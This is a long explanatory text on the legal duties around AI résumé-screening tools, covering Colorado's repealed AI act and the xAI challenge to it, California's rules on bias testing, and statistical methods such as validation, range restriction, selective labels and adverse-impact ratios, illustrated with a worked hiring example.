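An employer that discovered discrimination had 90 days to notify the attorney general. This gave employers an incentive to review their systems less thoroughly, since a thorough review was more likely to find something they had to report. An employer whose yearly review consisted of a conversation with the vendor would probably have had nothing to report.

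The employer also needed a risk-management programme that was reasonable for its size, its systems and the sensitivity of its data. Organisations with fewer than fifty full-time employees still owed reasonable care, but they could skip the programme and the assessment if they met conditions such as not training the system on their own data and sharing any comparable assessment they received from the vendor.

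### What the attorney general would have had to prove

An employer that complied with these duties, and with any rules the attorney general made, would have had a *rebuttable presumption* that it had used reasonable care. A court would have assumed that the employer was careful until the attorney general produced evidence that it wasn't. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, and the presumption applied only in enforcement cases. It would not have helped an employer against a rejected applicant who sued under ordinary discrimination law.

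The drafting was slightly circular. To get the presumption, the employer had to comply with a section that included the duty of reasonable care. Read literally, this meant the employer had to use reasonable care before a court could presume that it had. A court would probably have read the condition as requiring compliance only with the procedural duties.

The attorney general could have won by showing that the employer had missed a step, such as a yearly review, because the presumption would then not have applied.

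If the paperwork was complete, the attorney general would have needed evidence of carelessness from elsewhere. Suppose the vendor's manual disclosed the penalty for employment gaps, three applicants had complained about it, and the employer's own records showed that fewer women got interviews after an update. The attorney general could have argued that the risk was foreseeable, that a $3,000 comparison would have revealed it, and that a sensible employer would have made the comparison. The state would also have had to prove that the screener was a substantial factor in the decisions and that the impact it risked was *unlawful*. It may not have had to prove that any applicant was injured, because the duty concerned risks.

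The presumption was probably weaker than it sounds. In most civil cases, a presumption of this kind requires the other side to produce some evidence but doesn't move the burden of proof, and the attorney general would normally have had to prove carelessness anyway. The presumption may have mattered more in practice, because an attorney general with a small staff would probably have pursued companies with no assessment at all.

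### The xAI case and the repeal

Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed the act while urging lawmakers to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, according to Workforce Bulletin's *Colorado's Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI*. He later signed the delay to June 2026 in response to businesses that found the act complex and said they weren't ready, according to a later update to BABL AI's *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (2024).

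On 9 April 2026, xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, in federal court. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) describes AI systems as "promising instruments of enlightenment and free expression". The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* lists six constitutional claims, based on free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection. One of xAI's arguments was that the act would force developers to give up objective truth-seeking and promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice.

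The company also called the act unconstitutionally vague. According to Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act*, the company complained that the act failed to adequately define "high-risk artificial intelligence system", "algorithmic discrimination" and "historical discrimination", and that this invited arbitrary enforcement. The act defined the first two terms at some length, but it did not define "historical discrimination" or "reasonable care".

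Courts routinely apply "reasonable care" to drivers, doctors and shopkeepers, so the phrase is not hopelessly vague. But there is no body of decisions about résumé screeners comparable to the century of decisions about driving. The act let the attorney general fill that gap with rules on assessments and on the presumption, but he hadn't made them by April 2026, two months before the start date. Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* quotes his statement that he would make no rules until the legislative session ended. Employers deciding that April how much testing to buy had good reason to complain about the lack of guidance.

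The free-speech claim could have strengthened the vagueness claim, because the Supreme Court allowed more vagueness in business regulation than in laws that threaten speech in *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982). But a résumé score looks much more like business conduct than an essay by Grok does. The act also exempted general chatbots with a suitable use policy unless they became a substantial factor in a consequential decision. It limited a developer's duty to risks from "intended and contracted uses". Defenders of the act could therefore argue that Colorado was regulating hiring and lending, and that xAI could stay outside most of the act through its contracts.

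On 24 April the Justice Department moved to join the case, its first intervention in a challenge to state AI regulation, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department argued that Colorado violated the Equal Protection Clause by requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact and by exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* reports that the government filed its own complaint, alleging that the act compelled discrimination by race, sex and religion.

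The exemption's text covered a system only when it was used solely to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants in order to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. It would have covered an employer's use of a system to advertise a job more widely, but not a screening system that gave applicants extra points by race.

The argument about disparate impact is more serious and has little to do with AI. If a law penalises unequal results, employers may choose their practices with race in mind, a worry Justice Scalia raised about federal employment law in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). Defenders can answer that the act reached only disparate impact that was already unlawful, and that an employer can often reduce that impact by dropping a bad criterion for everyone. For example, removing the penalty for employment gaps also helps a man who spent two years looking after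 his father. If a court accepted the government's argument in full, much of American discrimination law would be at legal risk, including California's employment rules.

Businesses' other complaint was cost. The act offered some relief, such as exempting small organisations and allowing assessments to be reused, but it did not estimate the cost of compliance. Its successor has drawn the same objection. In October, Crenshaw complained that Colorado's Department of Law had published no quantitative analysis of what the new rules would cost, and asked for one. The request is fair, because nobody can compare the burden with the benefit when both are unknown.

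The court did not rule on any of these arguments before the legislature acted. On the day the Justice Department intervened, Weiser joined in asking for a stay. He said he didn't intend to enforce the act, or any replacement, until he had finished making rules. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted the stay on 27 April. It barred penalties and investigations for alleged violations up to 14 days after a decision on xAI's forthcoming motion for a preliminary injunction (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*, 2026). Polis signed the replacement act on 14 May (Colorado Department of Law, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules*, 2026).

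The repeal did not change the litigation timetable. xAI has 28 days from the adoption of final rules to file its motion, and those rules were still in draft at the hearing on 26 October. If the attorney general adopted them on 15 December, for example, xAI would have until 12 January, after the new act's start date. Its objections to the old definition of algorithmic discrimination no longer apply, and it would need other arguments to challenge the new act's provisions on notices and human review. Colorado's old ban is still a political target. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a federal proposal named the ban two months after the repeal.

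### California's test of the testing

California's employment rules have no such presumption. They ban discriminatory systems and make anti-bias testing relevant to a claim or a defence. A court may consider the quality, efficacy, recency and scope of the testing, its results, and the employer's response to them. It may also consider a lack of testing.

So the rules don't require the employer to test, but they make it risky not to. They also cover software that only helps a human decide. An employer that has a recruiter read all 300 Californian résumés may avoid the state's privacy rules on ADMT, but these rules would still apply.

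The rules do not define the six factors, so the table applies a sensible reading of each to two files the employer might have when a rejected applicant sues.

| Factor | Strong file | Weak file |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | A written method that another analyst could repeat, with the criteria for failure fixed beforehand | A one-page certificate from the vendor |
| Efficacy | The analyst adds a known penalty to a copy of the software, and the test detects it | Nobody has checked whether the test could detect a problem |
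| Recency | Covers the version in use; the employer tests again after each update | Covers a version the vendor replaced in 2024 |
| Scope | The employer's own applicants for this job; age and disability as well as sex and race; the cut-off at the top 100 | Other companies' applicants; sex and race only; scores but not the cut-off |
| Results | Full figures, including the finding that the gap penalty pushes women down the list | "No significant concerns" |
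| Response | The employer removes the penalty, repeats the test and records who approved the change | Someone forwards the report to a manager, who never replies |

Quality and efficacy overlap, but a well-designed test can still be ineffective. If very few disabled people have used a screener, for example, the test would have almost no chance of finding a problem that affects them. An analyst can easily check for this by planting a known fault, such as a ten-point penalty, and seeing whether the test detects it. If it doesn't, a clean result on the real screener is little evidence that the screener has no such problem.

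A bad response to the test results can undo the value of everything above it in the table. If the employer runs the strong file's test, learns about the gap penalty in September and keeps using it until March, the applicant's lawyer has a careful measurement of the disparity and proof that the employer knew about it. An employer that never tested has a weak defence, but it hasn't produced the applicant's strongest evidence.

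Some employers try to limit this danger by having lawyers commission the test, so that they can claim legal privilege over the results. But a party generally can't show a court the favourable parts of a privileged analysis and withhold the rest, so an employer that wants credit for its testing should expect to disclose the tests that went badly.

The value of a strong file also depends on the claim. If an applicant alleges that the employer chose the screener to keep out people over fifty, a record of testing for age bias and removing it is good evidence of innocent intent. Intent doesn't matter in a disparate-impact case. The file can help show that the disparity was small or that the criterion behind it was related to the job, but a careful employer can still lose if the screener had an unjustified impact. California's rules treat testing for bias as evidence and give it no further legal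 effect.

### Defences tied to frameworks

Some legislatures have offered more certainty by tying a defence to a published framework. The best known for AI is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. This voluntary guidance has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. An organisation following it should measure bias and document the results, but the framework doesn't prescribe how much risk is tolerable. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. Outside bodies can certify that an organisation meets them, but the certificate covers its management system, not any particular product.

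Colorado's repealed act used frameworks in two places. The risk-management programme had to be reasonable in light of NIST's framework, the ISO standard or an equivalent. The act also provided an affirmative defence, which the defendant has to prove, for a company that both discovered and cured a violation through user feedback it had encouraged, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) or internal review. The company also had to be otherwise in compliance with a recognised framework. For this defence, the text joined NIST and ISO with "and" rather than "or", so a company relying on those two needed both.

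Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, is easier on the defendant. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through feedback, through testing or by following state agencies' guidelines, whether or not it complies with a recognised framework. It can also rely on an internal review, but then it must substantially comply with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework.

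The Texas defence would rarely come up for the résumé screener. The Texas act prohibits using AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully, and disparate impact alone isn't enough to prove intent. An employer that didn't know about the gap penalty would probably not have violated the act in the first place. It could still face a claim under federal employment law, where the Texas defence doesn't apply.

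Ohio's 2018 data-security law is an older and more generous version of the idea. It gives a business a defence to certain lawsuits over data breaches if its written security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, whether or not the business found the breach itself. This makes more sense for security than it would for hiring, because some security frameworks list specific safeguards that an auditor can check for, such as limits on who can open a file. Nobody has a comparable list for keeping a résumé screener from discriminating.

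Such defences answer the complaint about vagueness, because a company that can't tell what "reasonable" means can at least hire someone who knows ISO 42001. But the company may then put policies, committees and training in place without ever checking its own interview rates. Colorado's version guarded against this fairly well, because the company had to find and fix an actual violation before it could rely on the framework as a defence.

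### A careful employer and a harmless screener

Minutes, budgets, sign-offs and framework certificates can show that the employer asked sensible questions, gave someone the authority to stop the launch and acted on what it learned. Test results and outcome data are evidence about the screener itself. A file can have excellent evidence about the employer and almost none about the screener, or the reverse.

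Suppose a careful employer tests its applicant screener for sex, race and age bias, finds none, and later learns that the tool marks down applicants who list a disability charity among their employers. Under Colorado's old duty of reasonable care, the employer might well have had a defense if a sensible employer wouldn't have foreseen the problem. The applicants still lost their interviews, and some may have good discrimination claims. A careless employer might skip the assessment and happen to buy a screener that treats everyone fairly. The attorney general could have pursued that employer for skipping the assessment, even though its applicants would have had no unfair treatment to complain of.

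Even good test results can't prove that a screener is harmless. Suppose an auditor submits 300 pairs of résumés, identical except for a graduation date that suggests the applicant's age, and the two scores match every time. The auditor can then be about 95% confident that the date changes the score in no more than 1% of similar cases (the standard rule of thumb is to divide three by the number of trials). The date could still affect up to 20 of 2,000 similar applicants. The auditor also hasn't tested whether the screener reacts to other signs of age, such as an old email provider.

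The employer should therefore limit its claim to what it tested, such as "We tested version 4.2 on 300 pairs in September and found no change in score," which someone else can check. A broader claim, such as "The screener does not discriminate on the basis of age," would go well beyond the evidence, and a single counterexample could make the whole assessment look unreliable.

A document's date also affects what it can prove. If a manager emailed before the launch to ask what the gap penalty does and waited for the answer, that is good evidence of care. A report commissioned after the first complaint may be a better study of the screener, but it can't show what the employer knew when it started rejecting people.

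## Describing the system and testing whether it works

An assessment needs to describe the system specifically enough that a test could show the description is wrong. A description such as "an AI-powered tool that helps our team identify top talent" cannot be tested, because no finding could contradict it.

### A description someone can check

The employer should write down what the screener is for, what goes in, what comes out, where the cut-off falls, whom it affects and what staff do with the output. The line about top talent might become:

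> Since March 2026 we have used version 4.2 of the screener to decide which applications for call-centre jobs a recruiter reads. It receives the text of the résumé and the job advertisement, but not the answers to our diversity questions. It gives each applicant a score from 0 to 100 and takes off ten points for any employment gap longer than six months. The recruiter opens the 100 highest-scoring résumés and can see the scores. In June, 2,000 people applied, and the lowest score in the top 100 was 71. The recruiter opened two more résumés from further down the list, and we rejected the other 1,898 applicants without anyone opening their résumés.

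An auditor could submit the same résumé with and without a seven-month gap to see whether the score moves by ten points, and check the access logs to see whether the recruiter opened 102 files or 40. If the employer hopes to save time, it should say how much. The CPPA, California's privacy agency, lists answering privacy requests faster as an example of a specific purpose, and a business could measure that. The employer might state its purpose as "to cut the time from application to first interview from 21 days to 10".

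The cut-off needs particular care because it is set by rank, so the score needed to make the top 100 can change from month to month. If only 500 people apply in July, the top 100 is a fifth of them, and someone who scored 65 might get an interview that they would not have gotten with the same résumé in June.

The description should also cover the steps before and after the software. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited a public employment agency in Barcelona whose analysts search a vendor's database and send shortlists to employers. She split the process into seven stages, from receiving the vacancy to the employer's choice, and listed what the agency could not see at each one. A description of the software alone would have missed most of these gaps. The platform let analysts filter by age and sex, but the agency kept no record of the keywords they typed. It also had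 no record of which candidates the platform left out, why analysts dropped others, or what happened after the shortlist. The vendor withheld its matching logic.

The employer using the résumé screener will also lack some information, and it should write "the vendor has not told us how the score weighs experience" instead of leaving the space blank. California helps fill such gaps by requiring a business that supplies another with ADMT trained on personal information to share the facts it has that the other business needs for its risk assessment.

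### Listing the harms

People who deal with the process will know of problems that the project team doesn't. The employer could ask rejected applicants, recruiters, call-centre supervisors and a local disability organisation what a stranger might misread on a résumé. A supervisor may point out that some of the best staff came back to work after years of caring for a parent. Complaints are useful too, but they undercount harm that applicants can't see, and few people know their score.

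Past incidents and experiments can also show which risks are foreseeable. Stanford HAI's *AI hiring tools can yield racial bias and systemic rejection* reports that a vendor's tool already in use disadvantaged Black and Asian applicants for some positions, which makes the same problem foreseeable for other buyers. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) found that language models preferred résumés they had generated themselves to résumés written by people, even when content quality was held constant. Their measure of this bias ranged from 67% to 82% across major models. If the screener runs on a language model, applicants who write their own résumés may lose out to applicants who use the same model to write theirs.

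The employer can find other harms by following one résumé through the process and asking at each step what could go wrong, who would suffer and whether anyone would notice. Engineers call this *failure mode and effects analysis*. For example, if an applicant uploads a two-column résumé, the software might read straight across both columns. The scorer would then receive scrambled text and return a low score, so nobody would open the file or discover the mistake. A failure that would go unnoticed like this is worth testing for even if it seems rare.

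The record might then look like this:

| Possible harm | Where the idea came from | Judgement | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carers lose ten points for a gap | Vendor's manual, a supervisor | Certain to happen; unclear how many lose an interview | Rescore June's applicants without the penalty |
| Two-column résumés get low scores | Following a résumé through | Plausible; the vendor has no test of layouts | Submit 50 résumés in both layouts |
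| People who don't use a chatbot rank lower | Published experiment | Plausible; the screener uses a language model | Have a chatbot rewrite 50 résumés without adding facts, then compare scores |
| One applicant receives another's score | Following a résumé through | Unlikely; 200 scores matched the log in May | Check again if the employer changes its application software |

The last row matters as much as the others because, if the employer leaves out the harms it thinks unlikely, a later reader can't tell whether it considered them. The entry should give the reason for the judgement, the date, the person who made it and the event that would reopen it. It should also quantify "unlikely" where it can. By the rule of thumb used earlier, 200 matches and no errors are compatible with an error rate of up to 1.5%, or 30 people in a round of 2,000. If the employer accepts that possible error rate,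 it should do so knowingly.

### What the score is supposed to predict

*Validity* is the degree to which evidence supports a particular use of a score. The screener could give the same résumé a score of 78 every time and still be useless for choosing call-centre staff. Even if it were valid for those jobs, it could be worthless for choosing accountants. A vendor's statement that its product "is validated" therefore means little until the employer knows which job it was validated for and against what outcome.

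*Content validation* compares what a tool assesses with what the job involves. People who know the job list its main tasks, such as calming an angry caller, applying the refund rules and typing while listening. They then judge whether the tool examines the skills those tasks require. A typing test clearly does so for typing. A résumé screener has less relevant evidence to use, perhaps earlier customer-service work and clear writing, and none of the listed tasks would justify the gap penalty. The employer can do this before it hires anyone, but it needs to know what the screener responds to. That is difficult when the vendor has trained a model on thousands of résumés and can't say which features affect its results.

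*Criterion validation* compares scores with an outcome, called the criterion. In a predictive study, the employer keeps applicants' scores and compares them with performance six months into the job. A concurrent study is quicker because the employer scores its current staff and uses performance data it already has. However, those staff have already been selected and trained, and their résumés may now list the job for which the system screens applicants.

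Either study depends on a sound criterion, and the convenient criteria have faults. Calls handled per hour will be higher for people who hurry callers off the line. How long someone stays in the job depends partly on whether they get the night shifts. A supervisor's rating is closer to what the employer cares about, but it may reflect the supervisor's prejudices. If the supervisor has seen the screener's score, the rating is also not independent of it.

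Vendors often use an earlier step in hiring as the criterion. *Better Together* (2025) reports two experiments in which finalists chosen with information from AI interviews passed the final interview about 20 percentage points more often than finalists chosen from résumés. This large difference is useful to an employer that trusts its final interview, but it doesn't show that the people hired did better work. Zhao and Wei (2026) review AI recruitment systems in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* and state the strongest claim that each kind of evidence can support. A better result on a company's past records, for example, does not prove better hiring or better job performance. They also warn that data on clicks and applications don't separate whether people were qualified, whether they were interested and whether the platform showed them the job at all.

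### A correlation of 0.20

Suppose the employer compares the scores of people it hired last year with their supervisors' ratings and finds a correlation of 0.20. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variation in one measure that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for. The score therefore accounts for 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04, or 4%, of the variation in the ratings. The other 96% comes from other factors, including training, luck, the supervisor's mood and abilities that don't appear on a résumé.

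This probably understates how well the score would sort all applicants. The employer hired mostly people with high scores, and a measure looks weaker when everyone in the sample is similar on it, just as height seems to matter little among professional basketball players. The usual correction for this *range restriction* is

R = r × u / √(1 + r² × (u² − 1))

where r is the correlation among the people hired, u is the standard deviation of scores among all applicants divided by the standard deviation among those hired, and R is the estimated correlation for all applicants. If u is 1.5, the top of the fraction is 0.20 × 1.5 = 0.30. The bottom is √(1 + 0.04 × 1.25), or about 1.025. R is therefore about 0.29, and the score would explain roughly 8.6% of the variance.

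If both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.29 means that an applicant in the top half of the scores has about a 59% chance of being in the top half for performance, compared with 50% if applicants were ranked at random. That difference could be useful over hundreds of hires, but it is a poor basis for confidence about any one applicant.

The correction rests on assumptions that the employer should state beside the result:

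- The relationship is a straight line across the whole range, including the scores of people nobody hired.
- Performance varies around that line by about the same amount at every score.
- The employer selected people on the score itself, and not on something else related to it.

The last assumption fails whenever an interview follows the screening, as it does here. The corrected figure depends more on the first assumption as the cut-off gets stricter. If only the top 5% of scores had a chance, as under the employer's present top-100 rule, u would be about 2.7 for bell-shaped scores, and the formula would raise the same 0.20 to 0.48. Most of that figure would come from the assumption about the other 95%, so an honest report gives the uncorrected number first.

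A more ordinary problem is that the sample may be too small. With 40 hires, a correlation of 0.20 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.12 to 0.48, so the study can't rule out that the score is useless or slightly harmful. The study would need nearly 100 hires for the interval around 0.20 to exclude zero. A small employer may never have that many and will then depend on the vendor's studies at other companies. Its assessment should describe how similar the jobs in those studies were to its own.

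### The people nobody hired

No formula can recover how the rejected applicants would have performed. Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised this in machine learning in 2017 as the *selective labels* problem, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). Medical researchers had long studied a similar problem, verification bias, which arises when doctors give the definitive test for a disease only to patients they select. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the extreme example of a model that accepts only people with a certain feature, all of whom succeed. The model's record looks perfect but contains no information about people without that feature.

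*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) examines whether two algorithms would choose better interviewees than a Fortune 500 company's recruiters did. The outcome was known only for applicants the company had interviewed, so the paper uses three methods, each with different assumptions.

The simplest approach was to look only at interviewed applicants, among whom those with high algorithmic scores were much more likely to get hired than those with low scores. The researchers also estimated results for the whole pool by giving extra weight to interviewed people who resembled the uninterviewed. This works if the recruiters hadn't relied on anything missing from the data, which was plausible because they had seen little beyond the résumé. By this estimate, the company would have hired 32% and 27% of the people the two algorithms selected, compared with 10% of those the recruiters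 selected. Finally, the company had randomly assigned applicants to résumé screeners, some of whom were stricter than others. Applicants who passed the stricter screeners did no better later, which suggests that the screeners weren't detecting a quality missing from the data.

The methods agree, which makes the result fairly convincing. But the outcome was getting hired, so the algorithms may partly have learned the company's hiring preferences. Li and colleagues had performance ratings and promotions for only a small subset of hires, and these were consistent with the result.

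The résumé screener's employer would find it harder to copy them. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue that standard corrections for a skewed sample often fail here, even when the data contain everything the decision-makers saw. Reweighting, for example, fails under a strict cut-off because it needs a few hired people who resemble the rejected ones. If the employer never interviews anyone ranked 1,500th, it has nobody to give the extra weight to.

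The employer can collect the missing evidence instead. In each hiring round, a recruiter could read 100 résumés drawn at random from the 1,900 below the cut-off, mixed in with the top 100 and with the scores hidden. At two minutes each, the extra reading takes a little over three hours. Suppose the recruiter would interview 40 of the top 100 and 12 of the random 100. The ranking is then clearly better than chance at finding people the recruiter would interview, but it also excludes an estimated 228 such people, with a margin of error from about 130 to 380. This test still measures only the recruiter's opinion. To learn about job performance, the employer would have to interview those 12, hire the ones who did well and track their performance along with everyone else's.

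### Testing the person who reviews the score

Employers often cite the recruiter as a safeguard. It is possible to test whether the recruiter corrects the software's mistakes, regardless of what a statute counts as human involvement.

An employer with decent logs can start with the *override rate*, the share of cases in which the reviewer departs from the software's recommendation. If the screener recommends 100 people for interview and the recruiter turns down three, the rate is 3%. That could mean that the screener is excellent or that the recruiter approves almost everything without much thought. A high rate is no easier to interpret. Zhao and Wei discuss evidence that managers who made more exceptions to a hiring test's recommendations ended up with worse hires. Time spent on each file and written reasons for overrides help a little, but the employer needs to know what the recruiter would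 have decided without the score.

Testing how the score affects recruiters' decisions requires a controlled comparison. Suppose six recruiters each read the same 120 old résumés. Each recruiter sees a random third with no score, a third with the score, and a third with the score and the vendor's explanation of it. Two recruiters see each résumé in each form. The employer also plants some errors, such as a score of 35 on a dozen résumés that call-centre managers have rated as strong. If recruiters choose 60% of those résumés when they see no score and 20% when they see the false one, they are deferring to the score over their own judgement. The exercise takes each recruiter about four hours, and because the résumés are old, no applicant loses an interview over a false score.

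Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) ran a similar but larger experiment in *No Thoughts Just AI*. They asked 528 people online to screen résumés for 16 occupations. In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five men. Two were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, all four about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unsuitable and was included to check that participants were paying attention. Participants first chose without help, then with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased by race.

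The analysis covered 1,526 rounds. For high-status jobs, participants favoured the white candidates 49% of the time without recommendations. This rose to 90% when the AI recommended only white candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only the other candidates. When the AI was moderately biased, the figures were 75% and 25%, close to the AI's own rates. Even participants who called the recommendations poor moved towards them in some conditions.

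These results are a serious warning about relying on a human reviewer, though the experiment's design made it easy to defer to the AI. The four suitable candidates were nearly interchangeable, so participants lost little by following the AI's advice, and it never recommended the unsuitable man. Most participants were not professional recruiters, and nobody's job depended on their choices. The experiment shows that a biased recommendation can determine the choice between closely matched candidates. It did not test whether people would accept plainly bad recommendations, so the employer's own test should include some.

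Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, came closer to contacting women and men at equal rates than its algorithm would have alone. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied 58,765 recruiting jobs there between April 2023 and July 2025. For each job, the system listed recommended candidates, and recruiters could examine or skip the list before searching the database themselves. The researchers divided the contact rate for women in the database by the rate for men, so a ratio of 1 would mean parity. Automatically contacting the top recommendations would have given a ratio of 0.70. Recruiters who skipped the list reached 0.81, and those who looked at it first reached 0.85.

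Recruiters chose when to use the list, often according to the job's difficulty or industry, so those last two figures may partly compare different kinds of vacancy. Comparing only jobs where they used it is safer. In those jobs, the top recommendations had a ratio of 0.71, and the people whom recruiters contacted from the list had a ratio of 0.79, so the recruiters were correcting some of the imbalance. They had advantages that the online participants lacked, including their own search engine and profiles with names and photographs removed. Jobindex doesn't know who was hired, so the study can't show whether the corrections produced better matches.

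A reviewer's vigilance can also depend on how good the software is. Dell'Acqua's earlier experiment, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, found that recruiters working with lower-quality AI learned to work with it better and improved their performance. This effect came mainly from the more experienced recruiters. An employer that upgrades to more accurate screening software should test its recruiters again, since they may have stopped looking for mistakes.

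Between tests, the employer could hide the score on one file in ten until the recruiter has recorded a decision. The log would then show how often the recruiter changes that decision after seeing the score and, for people who are hired, whether the change was an improvement.

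## Measuring differences between groups

A screener can predict job performance reasonably well and still send far fewer women than men to interview. The employer can check for this by comparing each group's *selection rate*, which is the number of its members who move forward divided by the number who applied. If 120 of 400 male applicants get an interview, the men's rate is 30%. If 69 of 300 female applicants get one, the women's rate is 23%. The impact ratio is 23% divided by 30%, or 0.77, so a woman's chance of an interview was about three-quarters of a man's.

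Since 1978, federal agencies have judged such ratios by the *four-fifths rule*, part of their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the text issued by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (2024), a ratio below 0.80 is generally evidence of *adverse impact*, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for one group, whatever the reason. The agencies can also find adverse impact above 0.80 if the gap is significant "in both statistical and practical terms" or the employer discouraged a group from applying. They can disregard a ratio below 0.80 if the gap is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant.

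The ratio can change greatly if the employer compares failure rates instead of pass rates. If 98% of men and 90% of women pass a background check, the ratio of pass rates is 0.92, which suggests little disparity, but women fail five times as often as men. An assessment should therefore give the counts as well as the ratio.

### Telling a gap from luck

Even if a screener treated men and women identically, their selection rates would differ a little by chance. The *two-proportion test* compares the observed gap with the variation that chance would typically produce:

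z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the combined selection rate. For the 400 men and 300 women, p is 189/700, or 27%, and the denominator is 0.034. The gap of 0.07 is about 2.1 times that, so z is about 2.1. If there were no underlying difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 4% of the time. This probability is the *p-value*. Analysts conventionally call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 5%, which corresponds to a z above 1.96 or below −1.96. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a case about jury selection, the Supreme Court used a similar threshold of two or three standard deviations.

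A *confidence interval* gives the range of underlying ratios reasonably compatible with the data. The table gives 95% intervals for three invented employers.

| Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | z | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 of 400 (30%) | 69 of 300 (23%) | 0.77 | 2.1 | 0.59 to 0.99 |
| 12 of 40 (30%) | 7 of 30 (23%) | 0.78 | 0.6 | 0.35 to 1.74 |
| 12,000 of 40,000 (30%) | 8,700 of 30,000 (29%) | 0.97 | 2.9 | 0.94 to 0.99 |

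The employer with 700 applicants has fairly good evidence of a real gap. At the men's rate, 21 more women would have had interviews. But the z-test only checks whether the two rates are equal, and the interval for the ratio runs up to 0.99. The employer can therefore say that women probably had a lower chance of an interview, but can't say with much confidence that the underlying ratio is below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80. The test also doesn't show why the rates differ. The cause might be the penalty for employment gaps or differences in experience.

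With 70 applicants, almost the same ratio is very weak evidence of a difference between men and women. If the employer had picked one more woman and one fewer man, the ratio would have been 0.97. It would still be wrong to report only "no significant difference", because the test could hardly have found one. With 12 of the 40 men selected, the gap would have been significant only if three or fewer women had been selected. The employer has too few applicants to tell whether its selection process favors men.

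The employer with 70,000 applicants has the highest z and the smallest gap. Chance is a poor explanation for the gap. One percentage point may not matter much for any one applicant, but it amounts to 300 women losing interviews. Statistics can't determine whether the gap is worth fixing in a pool of that size, and the answer may depend on how easily the employer could fix the cause.

### New York City's two formulas

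The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the city's formulas. For a tool that scores people, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the *scoring rate*, the share of a group that scores above the median for the whole sample. The auditor calculates the ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women.

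Comparing how often each group scores above the median can miss a disparity at the cut-off a recruiter actually uses. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The city's ratio for scores is 1.00. But if the recruiter opens only the top 100 résumés, and those belong to 75 men and 25 women, the selection rates are 7.5% and 2.5%, and the ratio is 0.33.

Before New York City finished the rule, a team from Holistic AI described a related weakness in a comment on the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* page, saying that score distributions with two peaks could make the measure misleading. The rule sets only a minimum, so a good auditor will also report the ratio at the actual cut-off.

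The rule doesn't require a significance test or a confidence interval. It lets an employer use test data if the employer has too few records for a "statistically significant bias audit", but it doesn't define that phrase. The phrase is strange because significance is a property of a result, not of an audit.

A statistical test would have been informative in the city's example. The rate was 170 of 390 for Black applicants and 412 of 797 for white applicants, which gives the ratio of 0.84 mentioned earlier. That ratio passes the four-fifths rule, but z is 2.6, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. The example also leaves out 250 people whose sex or race was unknown.

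### Small groups and many comparisons

The city's other example is an audit of a tool that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Among the combined groups, the 16 Hispanic men and the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men share the highest scoring rate, 75%. Three of those four men scored above the median. If the fourth had too, that one score would have raised their rate to 100% and lowered every other group's ratio by about a quarter.

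In the same audit, the ratio of 0.58 for white applicants looks alarming but could be due to chance. A chi-square test comparing all seven racial and ethnic groups at once gives a p-value of about 0.33. If the tool treated the groups alike, differences at least this large would appear in about a third of such audits.

The city lets auditors leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data and the published summary gives the reason, the number of applicants in the group and their rate. In the larger example, seven of 17 Native American women moved forward, for a ratio of 0.79. One more would have raised it to 0.90, so leaving them out is defensible. But a group's share of the data doesn't reliably show whether the group is large enough to test. In a pool of 70,000, a group of 1,300 is easily large enough but falls below 2%. The four men in the culture-fit example are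 2.4% of their sample, so the auditor has to include them.

Leaving out the combined groups would be worse. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply, and the tool selects 20 Black women, 40 Black men, 40 white women and 20 white men. The selection rate is 30% for women, men, Black applicants and white applicants. Every ratio in the separate tables for sex and race is therefore 1.00, even though Black women are selected at half the rate of Black men.

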